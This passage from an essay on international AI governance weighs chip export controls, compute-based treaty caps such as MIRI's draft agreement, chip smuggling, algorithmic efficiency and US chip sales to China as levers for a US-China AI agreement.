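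Counter-leverage of this kind makes it hard for either government to force the other into an AI agreement. It could still help sustain an agreement that both wanted, since each could punish a breach. But both sides would need to keep their chokepoints, and each is spending heavily to end its dependence on the other's.

### Is computing power the right thing to bargain over?

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues make the best-known case for governing AI through chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They point out that large data centres are hard to hide, chips can be counted, suppliers can withhold them, and very few firms make them. Data and algorithms have none of these advantages. Governments could use chips to see who is training large models, steer resources towards safer uses and enforce rules, for instance by requiring several parties to approve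 a very large training run. Sastry and colleagues also warn that such controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and recommend excluding small-scale computing.

Some treaty proposals go much further. In 2025, researchers at MIRI, which wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At a realistic 40% of top speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit, while a secret cluster of 1,600 would need 18 days.

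Smuggled chips therefore threaten a cap far more than they threaten a lead. A country with a tenth of its rival's computing power would remain far behind after smuggling in another 1,600 chips, but the same number would be enough to seriously breach MIRI's cap. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 400 times as many had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Export controls also don't remove chips that a country already owns, so members of an agreement would have to declare theirs and accept inspections.

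Better algorithms would also weaken an agreement that relies on limiting computing power. If the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, after two years a run of 10^24 operations achieves what used to take 10^26. MIRI's draft would restrict some AI research for this reason, but research is much harder to monitor than a data centre. Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between computing power and risk is itself uncertain and changing.

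Supporters of selling chips to China think that withholding them wastes leverage. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, the United States decided to allow H200 sales because China would get chips that a newer generation had already surpassed, and the revenue would help pay for the next generation. Sales could also keep Chinese developers writing for Nvidia's software. This argument has some force for an international agreement, because a country that has learned to do without American chips has little to lose by leaving the agreement. But Elcano doubts that sales would make China dependent, since Chinese developers can move to other chips within months. Beijing has also been turning the chips away. By 11 May 2026, American officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues.

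Sceptics reply that a hardware advantage won't last long enough to matter. Huawei is about four years behind the frontier, while an agreement on dangerous AI might have to last for decades. China would gain more from access to Nvidia's chips than that lag suggests, because Nvidia keeps improving them and makes far more than Huawei does. Access could be a reason for Beijing to sign an agreement in the next few years, but it probably wouldn't be enough to keep China in through the 2030s if Chinese factories had caught up by then. MIRI's draft agreement depends on governments sharing a fear of superhuman AI, which would give them a reason to stay even after they could make their own chips.
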